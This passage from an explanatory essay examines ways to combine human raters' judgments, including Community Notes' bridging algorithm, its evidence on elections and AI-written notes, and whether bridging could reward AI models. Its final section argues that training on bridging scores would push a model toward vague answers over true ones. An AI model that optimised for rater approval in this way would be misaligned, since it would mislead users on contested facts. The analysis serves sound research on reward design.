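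People might also make the opposite mistake. If those who say "false" think that half the public says "true", while those who say "true" correctly predict 40%, the average prediction is 46%. This is higher than the actual share, so the rule picks "false". In all these cases, the result depends on what the camps believe about each other, not on evidence about the claim.

Partisans could also lie about how many evaluators they expect to agree with them, since a low prediction helps their answer win. Prelec and colleagues suggest rewarding people for accurate predictions as well as for their answers. The developer can check predictions against the actual votes, so rewarding accurate ones doesn't require knowing the correct answers, as a bonus for correct answers would.

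The rule is also harder to apply when raters rank several answers, as AI developers often ask them to do. Four answers have 24 possible orders, and few people could predict how often others would choose each one. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the rule to rankings by using partial votes and predictions.

### Reweighting raters to match a population

A developer can give more weight to raters from a group that is underrepresented in the pool. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, calculate the weight by dividing the group's share of the target population by its share of the pool. If a pool has seven raters from camp A and three from camp B, but the target is half from each, each camp A rater gets a weight of 0.71 and each camp B rater gets 1.67. Each camp's votes then total five,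 so if the camps vote opposite ways on a claim, the result is a tie.

This is the same as giving the parties equal weight, except that the ratings can be weighted to match any population. It also makes the result less precise, because more of it depends on three people. By a standard formula, the ten weighted ratings are about as precise as 8.4 unweighted ones.

Eckman and colleagues tested statistical weighting on 3,000 tweets with simulated raters who were more or less inclined to call language offensive. The researchers repeated labels from the underrepresented group instead of applying fractional weights. This brought the trained model's probabilities closer to the share of the population that would call a tweet offensive, but the model's yes-or-no accuracy barely changed. Weighting didn't help with hate speech across the full set of tweets, though it looked more promising on ambiguous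 tweets.

t'Serstevens, Cerina and Piccillo (2024), in *Fake News Detection via Wisdom of Synthetic & Representative Crowds*, applied reweighting to judgments of truth. They had 2,030 Americans rate the accuracy of 5,513 tweets about COVID-19 and politics. From these ratings, they predicted how people of each party, age, gender and state would rate every tweet, then weighted the predictions to match the US population.

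The average scores from Democrats and Republicans had a correlation of −0.04, which the researchers call "a chilling finding". Much of this apparent disagreement is probably noise, because each tweet had fewer than eight ratings on average. Correlations were also low between men's and women's scores (0.13) and between younger and older people's (0.09). In Resnick and colleagues' study, which had many more ratings of each article, liberals and conservatives agreed far more closely.

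More importantly, the choice of raters determined which party seemed to spread more fake news. According to both a population-weighted crowd and a politically balanced one, Democrats were less likely than the average user to share it. When only Republicans' ratings counted, Republicans were less likely to share it. Reweighting can't settle which definition of fake news is correct, because a population's average belief can be wrong.

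### Modelling each rater

Developers can also wait until after training to combine the ratings. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained a model with a shared representation of each text and a separate output for each rater. If seven of ten outputs for a new claim are "true" and three are "false", the developer can see the split instead of only the majority label.

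This model predicted the majority label for hate speech slightly better than one trained on majority labels. On 27,665 social media posts labelled by 18 raters, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy for rare categories) was 59.5, compared with 57.3. It took only about 9% longer to train. Results for emotions were mixed, partly because some raters had labelled too few posts to model well.

The spread of the model's outputs also matched disagreement between raters better than standard uncertainty measures did. On contested claims, a developer could use this spread to decide which answers to send to people with time to search for evidence. But the evaluation measured how well the model predicted raters' labels, so a model that reproduced a partisan majority's errors would score well.

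*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters by how often they agree, then models each group. In its tests on subjective tasks, this method outperformed both majority labels and separate models of each rater, and needed less computation. Such groups might reveal political camps even if the developer never asked raters about their party, though they could also reflect age or how raters read the instructions.

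### Choosing a jury

Jury learning makes the developer choose explicitly whose judgment counts. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each of 17,280 raters would score the toxicity of a comment. The developer specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six liberals and six conservatives. The software repeatedly draws juries of raters who fit that description, averages the predicted scores within each jury, and reports the median of these averages.

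The choice of jury can determine the verdict on a contested claim, as the mix of raters did in the earlier 90%/30% example. The software can search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict, which would show how much that verdict depends on the jury's political make-up.

Gordon and colleagues asked online moderators to design juries and analysed 16 of the juries. Using these juries instead of a standard model changed an average of 13.6% of decisions, mostly on comments that had divided raters more than usual. The moderators greatly increased the share of non-white and non-binary jurors but hardly changed the shares of liberals and conservatives, so the 13.6% figure is weak evidence about the effect of political balance.

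The researchers call their approach procedural justice and don't claim that its outcomes are fair. Even a carefully chosen jury can be wrong about a factual claim, and its members' predicted reactions are not the same as the judgments they would reach after examining the evidence.

### What each rule needs to know

Each rule needs different information beyond the verdicts on a single claim:

| Rule | What the developer needs |
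|---|---|
| Dawid and Skene's method | Each rater's labels on many claims, and known answers to disputed ones if a majority may share an error |
| Surprisingly popular rule | Each rater's prediction of how others will answer |
| Reweighting | Each rater's group, and that group's share of the target population |
| Modelling each rater | Enough labels from each rater to predict that person's judgments |
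| Jury learning | The same, plus raters' characteristics and a decision about who should serve |

Of these methods, only the surprisingly popular rule can work on a single claim with anonymous raters. The others need records that link labels to individuals or groups, and the preference data available to outside researchers often lacks them. A developer who has those records can also use them for bridging, which rewards content that gets high ratings from people who usually disagree.

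## Does requiring agreement across political camps work?

Requiring agreement across political camps helps select corrections that both sides accept, but it leaves many false claims uncorrected on the most divisive subjects. X uses such a rule to decide which user-written notes appear under posts, and Meta has adopted a similar one. On a social network, a missing note leaves the post as it was. An AI model has to answer a question whether or not its raters agree, so the same rule could work quite differently in training.

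### When people choose what to judge

Researchers decide what people rate in most crowd experiments, but users of a live platform choose for themselves, and their choices can be partisan even when every judgement is correct.

Community Notes began in January 2021 as a Twitter pilot called Birdwatch. Contributors write notes and rate each other's as helpful or unhelpful. In *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other*, Allen, Martel and Rand (2022) found that contributors to the pilot were more likely to judge posts by political opponents negatively and to rate opponents' notes as unhelpful. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026) review this and later research in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, and report that party often predicted judgements better than the content did.

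Many of the flags were probably still justified. Professional fact-checkers evaluated 57 of the flagged tweets, and at least one agreed that the tweet was misleading in 86% of cases, according to MIT Sloan. Requiring only one fact-checker to agree is a lenient test. Later research by Martel and others, also reviewed by Mohammadi and colleagues, found that contributors with strong political motives flagged twice as many posts as others, without a notable drop in quality.

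A larger comparison, *Crowdsourced Fact-Checking at Twitter* (Saeed, Traub and colleagues, 2022), matched 2,208 tweets from the pilot to professional fact-checks. Excluding ties and unclear verdicts, contributors and professionals agreed on 87% of tweets. But contributors called nearly everything misleading, including 126 of the 144 tweets that matched a claim rated credible, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.06. Some of the mismatches arose because a tweet contained several claims and the two groups had checked different ones, but the 87% still mostly reflects that contributors look for misleading posts and professionals mostly check false claims.

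The early pilot showed a note if at least 84% of its ratings were favourable. That rule works badly when one camp does most of the rating. In an example from Saeed and colleagues, a note pointed out that Joe Biden was president and linked to PolitiFact and the Associated Press. Twelve of its 14 raters called those sources unreliable.

### How the bridging algorithm works

Twitter replaced the 84% rule with a bridging algorithm, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe. It counts a helpful rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and predicts each rating as

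μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n).

Here μ reflects how readily contributors as a whole rate notes helpful. The rater's term, i(u), is higher for people who are generous to all notes, and the note's term, i(n), is higher for notes that people like regardless of viewpoint. The last part multiplies the rater's viewpoint score by the note's, which raises the prediction when the two scores have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs.

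The algorithm does not use raters' party affiliation as an input. It estimates all the terms together from past ratings, so people who tend to like the same notes end up with similar viewpoint scores. These scores often follow political lines because political disagreement explains so much of how people rate notes.

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Drop raters with fewer than ten ratings and notes with fewer than five.
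2. Estimate the terms, and provisionally label a note helpful if its own term is at least 0.40 and not helpful if it is −0.08 or less.
3. Drop raters whose early ratings matched these labels less than 66% of the time, and authors whose notes did poorly.
4. Estimate the terms again from the remaining ratings.
5. Show the notes that still score at least 0.40.

In the original data, step 3 removed about half of the raters. The step is meant to exclude careless or hostile people, but it could also exclude honest people who often disagree with the consensus. Contributors gain "rating impact" when their ratings match a note's final status, and new contributors must earn enough of it before they can write notes. Like bonuses for matching fact-checkers, this gives people a reason to predict the outcome instead of reporting what they think.

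X has since made the system more complicated. Its documentation for Community Notes (2025) describes several versions of the model, which apply the same logic to different sets of ratings, such as those from countries where the programme is well established. X has also added exceptions to the basic threshold. If more raters than expected mark a note "incorrect", given how those raters usually behave, the note needs a higher score or can't appear at all. A score of 0.40, the threshold in the 2022 paper, therefore doesn't guarantee that a note will appear today. This check resembles the surprisingly popular rule, but the model makes the predictions instead of the raters.

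### A note that one camp loves

Suppose that camp A supplies 80% of the raters and camp B 20%. Viewpoint scores are +1 for everyone in camp A and −1 for everyone in camp B, the general level is 0.2, and all raters are equally generous. Two notes compete to appear under the same post:

| | Helpful to camp A | Helpful to camp B | Plain vote | Note's viewpoint score | Note's own term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
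| Partisan note | 95% | 15% | 79% | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Shared note | 76% | 70% | 75% | 0.03 | 0.53 |

The partisan note wins a plain vote because camp A is much larger. Under bridging, it falls short of the 0.40 threshold, while the shared note passes. For a rater from camp A, the partisan note's terms add up to 0.2 + 0.35 + 0.40 = 0.95. For a rater from camp B, the viewpoint term changes sign, so the sum is 0.15.

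In this simplified example, a note's own term is the average of the two camps' ratings, with each camp weighted equally, minus the general level. Bridging therefore works much like a politically balanced crowd, but without asking anyone's party, and it requires a note to score highly before anyone else sees it. It also has the same main weakness, because a false note that appealed equally to both camps would pass.

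The real algorithm also penalises large terms when it estimates them, and the penalty on a note's own term is five times the penalty on its viewpoint score. This matters most when only one camp has rated a note. Suppose 95% of camp A's raters like a note and nobody from camp B has seen it. The ratings are 0.75 above the general level, and the total penalty is smallest when the algorithm assigns 0.625 of that to viewpoint and only 0.125 to the note itself, so one camp's approval falls far short of what a note needs.

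But the rule doesn't strictly require a majority on each side. If everyone in camp A and 40% of camp B liked a note, the note's own term would be 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50, and the note would pass unless one of X's additional rules stopped it.

### What displayed notes achieve

Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, tested the algorithm on users outside the programme. In December 2021, they showed 7,387 people potentially misleading tweets with or without notes. People who saw a note selected by the bridging algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet. Notes selected by the 84% rule reduced agreement by 22%, which was no better than the average for all the notes in the test. Both Republicans and Democrats also found the bridging algorithm's notes more helpful than the comparison notes, Republicans by about 10 percentage points and Democrats by about three.

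In a second survey, with 15,935 people and 46 notes, the notes reduced agreement by about 26%. The chosen algorithm's 41% reduction in the first survey may have been partly luck, because the researchers had used that survey to help choose among algorithms. The second survey also included some notes that scored too low for public display. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, which is a good result for a rule meant to reach both. Yet notes can meet the requirement for cross-party agreement and still appeal much more to one party. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans.

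In a separate experiment on the live site, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts than people who didn't.

These results show that the notes persuade people, but a well-written false note might also persuade them. The comparisons with professional fact-checkers described above don't establish that the notes are accurate, because they concern flags from the pilot and not notes that had passed the bridging rule.

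### How many notes appear, and how late

The public never sees most notes. Mohammadi and colleagues analysed all 1,614,743 notes that contributors wrote between January 2021 and January 2025. Only 8.3% became visible, and 87.7% stayed in the category "needs more ratings". Contributors had proposed notes on roughly a million posts, and 13.55% of those posts received a visible one.

The proportion of notes that fail overstates the problem, because contributors often write several competing notes on the same post and use many notes to argue that the post doesn't need one. The most annotated post in the data, by Donald Trump in August 2023, shows his mugshot with a caption about "election interference". Contributors wrote 90 notes on it, and none became visible. That may be the right outcome, since the caption is more a political slogan than a checkable claim.

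Visible notes also tend to arrive late. They took 26 hours on average, although a few very slow notes can raise an average a lot. Earlier research reviewed in the same paper put the delay at 15 hours, by which time a post had typically reached 80% of its audience. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) examines notes that appeared but later vanished as more ratings came in. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) connects this kind of instability to a small group of very active raters.

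### The 2026 midterms

Two reviews looked at notes before the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026, one on X and one on Meta's platforms. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, looked for posts on X that made false claims about the elections and found notes on only 13 of them. According to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), NewsGuard put the share without a note at 93.1%. If that is a share of posts, the sample was about 188. NewsGuard chose the posts, so the figure describes falsehoods that a professional monitor noticed and is weak evidence about posts in general. At least four false claims by Elon Musk, X's owner, had no note.

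Meta replaced its US fact-checking programme with notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta says on its *Community Notes* page, last updated in September 2026, that it "does not decide what gets rated or written". For *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes that appeared between October 4 and November 3. An AI model, Claude Haiku, classified about a quarter of them (1,669) as being about US politics. Mantzarlis checked 5% of the classifications by hand and agreed with 90% of that sample.

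Some of these notes corrected politicians, whom Meta had not allowed its professional fact-checkers to flag. But many gave opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking facts. Meta publishes only the notes that succeed, so outsiders can't tell how many political notes failed, or why. The collection is also incomplete, averaging 210 notes a day against the 240 that Meta reports.

An earlier comparison started from professional fact-checks. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked up posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had checked since April 2025. The table puts the results next to the others:

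| Posts | Who chose them | Share with a visible note |
|---|---|---|
| X posts with at least one proposed note, 2021–2025 | Contributors | 13.55% |
| X posts with false claims about the midterms | NewsGuard | 6.9% |
| X posts that AFP had fact-checked | AFP | 20.5% |
| Instagram posts that AFP had fact-checked | AFP | 3.0% |

Meta replied that its programme is newer than X's and labels twice as many posts a day as its professional fact-checkers used to. Both claims could be true even if the programme misses most of what the professionals would have caught. AFP earns money from Meta's remaining fact-checking programme, so it isn't disinterested, though that doesn't obviously affect whether a particular post has a note.

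### Notes written by AI

In late 2025, X began letting AI accounts write notes, which human contributors rate the same way they rate notes written by people. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a US think tank, covers X's public data from September 2025 to March 2026. In that period, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total. Of the AI notes, 18.0% became visible, compared with 8.9% of human notes. By these figures, AI wrote about one in seven of the notes that readers saw.

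The report also finds that, among notes that raters finally judged helpful or not helpful, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes were judged helpful. It treats this as a better measure of quality because it doesn't count unreviewed notes as failures. The report also suggests that more rater attention could nearly double the number of visible notes.

The label "needs more ratings" doesn't always mean that a note has had too few ratings. A note also keeps that label if hundreds of people rate it and its score falls between the two thresholds, as happens when the camps disagree. Leaving these notes out therefore removes many of the contested cases. The published figures imply that about 20% of AI notes reached a verdict, compared with 13% of human notes. The AI notes' advantage therefore comes partly from reaching a verdict more often and partly from doing better when they reach one.

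The AI notes may have been rated well because of how they were written. Raters praised them for being direct, neutral and well sourced, though they often called the notes unnecessary. The AI accounts may also have picked easier posts, because their operators decide which posts they respond to. Comparing AI and human notes on the same posts would help separate these two explanations. The study measured whether raters liked the notes, not whether the notes were true.

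Among notes that reached a verdict, the median time was similar for AI notes (6.0 hours) and human notes (6.3 hours), since both wait for human raters. But AI notes needed 304 ratings for each success, compared with 908 for human notes.

The AI writers are also less independent than one would expect from their number. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, reports that X runs the six accounts that dominate AI note writing. Independent raters still decide which notes appear, but X strongly influences which corrections they consider.

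### No note where the camps disagree most

The main objection to bridging is that it fails on the claims that most need correction. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the programme across languages, warns that it may neglect claims that are "verifiably true or false, but contentious". Angie Holan of the International Fact-Checking Network fears that "the claims that matter most, especially the polarizing ones, go unnoted".

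The toy example shows why this could happen. With a general level of 0.2, the two camps' approval rates must average at least 60% for a note to pass. If 95% of camp A approves of an accurate correction, at least 25% of camp B must also approve. A correction that almost everyone in camp B rejects never appears, however strong its evidence.

A small group can also block notes on purpose. Suppose half of camp B's raters, or 10% of all raters, decide to rate the shared note unhelpful whatever it says. Camp B's approval falls from 70% to 35%, and the note's own term falls from 0.53 to about 0.36, below the threshold. The filter on unreliable raters might catch these raters, but Mohammadi and colleagues cite research that ran the algorithm on more than 15,000 simulated datasets and found that even a small fraction of bad raters could suppress helpful notes.

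Missing notes alone don't prove the objection, because a false post may also lack a note if nobody wrote one or too few people rated it. The NewsGuard and AFP figures can't be used to separate these cases from real disagreement. DiResta describes a clearer case. After the Los Angeles mayoral election, influencers claimed that officials had rigged the count against the candidate Spencer Pratt. The governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement disputed the claim, and both people and AI accounts wrote notes, but none passed. This is a single case that DiResta chose as an illustration, but the notes clearly failed for lack of agreement rather than lack of effort.

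The best large-scale evidence comes from *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026), which re-estimated X's basic model on 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes. It found that raters disagree along at least two dimensions, while the model allows for only one. Among notes that had many ratings and barely divided people politically, 71.5% of those with little disagreement on the second dimension became visible, compared with 11.7% of those with the most.

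All the notes had plenty of ratings, so a shortage of ratings can't explain that drop. The result confirms that disagreement keeps notes hidden, including disagreement that isn't about left and right. It doesn't show how many of the hidden notes were accurate, and some probably deserved to stay hidden. Twitter's researchers tried a second dimension in 2022, but it hardly improved predictions on the much smaller dataset they had then.

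*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* concludes that many factually accurate notes on politically sensitive subjects remain unpublished. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US election never appeared. The exact percentage depends on the group's judgement of which notes were accurate, but the finding agrees with the other evidence.

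### The case for staying silent

Defenders can accept most of this and still prefer bridging. Wojcik and colleagues made the algorithm strict because they thought showing bad notes would do more harm to the community and to Twitter's reputation than missing good ones. In Asterisk's interview *The Making of Community Notes*, one of the makers of Community Notes says the team wanted notes on polarising subjects to be found helpful "even by people who normally disagree".

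A note also has to convince the people who are inclined to believe the post. If camp B rejects a correction, displaying it may change few minds in camp B and may make the programme look partisan. The concern about trust is reasonable, and the larger gain in helpfulness among Republicans supports it. The argument about belief is weaker because survey respondents saw notes that had scored well, which leaves open how camp B would react to an accurate note that its raters had rejected. Some readers who aren't raters might still learn from such a note.

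The rule could also improve contributors' behaviour. If only broadly acceptable notes appear, people have a reason to write neutrally and cite sources that the other side trusts. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) studies how contributors' behaviour changed after the switch to bridging, and its title indicates that polarization fell. If contributors were learning to agree, one might expect a larger share of notes to pass, but *Consensus Stability* reports that the visible share is around 10% and falling. The two findings are compatible if the number of notes has grown faster than the number of ratings.

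Some disagreement also comes from bad writing rather than the facts. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an experiment with over 800 participants in which people who got critical feedback from a language model were more likely to write better notes. But better wording can't persuade someone determined to reject a correction, and the Pratt case suggests that some subjects attract many such people.

Bridging is a sensible way to choose what to display if the platform treats a missing note as a lack of agreement and uses another method, such as professional fact-checking, for serious claims that stay unresolved. If bridging replaces fact-checking entirely, it leaves the largest gaps during election season.

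### Could bridging train an AI model?

A developer could apply the same formula to AI answers. Raters would judge each answer helpful or not, the algorithm would estimate the answer's own term, and training would use that term as the reward. The main benefit is that the larger camp could no longer decide which answers are rewarded just by having more raters. The developer also wouldn't need to know any rater's party, only which ratings came from the same person.

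The difficulty is that training has no equivalent of leaving a post without a note. A model must say something, and the reward ranks whatever answers it might give. Take the earlier example of a policing programme that had no effect on crime, which camp A opposes and camp B supports, and keep the general level at 0.2:

| Answer | Helpful to camp A | Helpful to camp B | Answer's own term |
|---|---|---|---|
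| It had no effect (true) | 90% | 30% | 0.40 |
| The evidence is mixed | 70% | 70% | 0.50 |
| It cut crime by half | 10% | 80% | 0.25 |

Bridging correctly ranks the false claim last, but it ranks the vague answer first. If the starting model gave the first two answers equally often, training at the strength used in the earlier example (β = 10) would make it choose the vague one 73% of the time. On a social network, bridging merely withholds corrections, but using it in training would teach the model to avoid the truth.

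A politically balanced crowd would produce the same ranking, because it would average the same ratings. The developer wants to know whether an answer is true but asks raters whether it is helpful. Asking them instead whether a cited source supports the answer would probably make "the evidence is mixed" less popular in both camps, because the source would show that the evidence isn't mixed.

Cost is another obstacle. In Twitter's original data, the notes that entered the algorithm had 18 ratings each on average. At a dollar per judgement, rating 10,000 AI answers that thoroughly would cost $180,000. The raters would also have to judge enough of the same answers for the algorithm to compare the raters with each other. Most answers would need predicted ratings instead.

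The closest trial tested Supernotes, a system that Mohammadi and colleagues describe. A language model reads the existing notes on a post and writes several new candidates. A second model predicts how a simulated jury of diverse raters would judge each one, and the system keeps the best. Contributors found the results significantly more helpful than the best human-written notes. This shows that an AI system can produce text that appeals across viewpoints when a developer selects for that appeal. It doesn't show that the text becomes more accurate. The system also chose among finished notes and didn't change the model that wrote them.

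X's AI note writers are a similar live test, with success also measured by raters' approval. Testing bridging as a training signal would require training separate copies of one model on bridging scores, plain majority votes and checks against sources. The test would then compare the copies' errors on contested claims that have well-established answers, and count how often each copy answers vaguely when a question has a clear answer.

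Until someone runs such a trial, a narrower use of bridging is safer. A developer could first remove answers that conflict with good evidence, then use bridging to choose among the rest for tone and clarity. When the camps disagree sharply about whether an answer is true, the developer could leave it out of training and send it to people with time to research it. Bridging is tolerable on X because the platform can similarly show no note when raters disagree.
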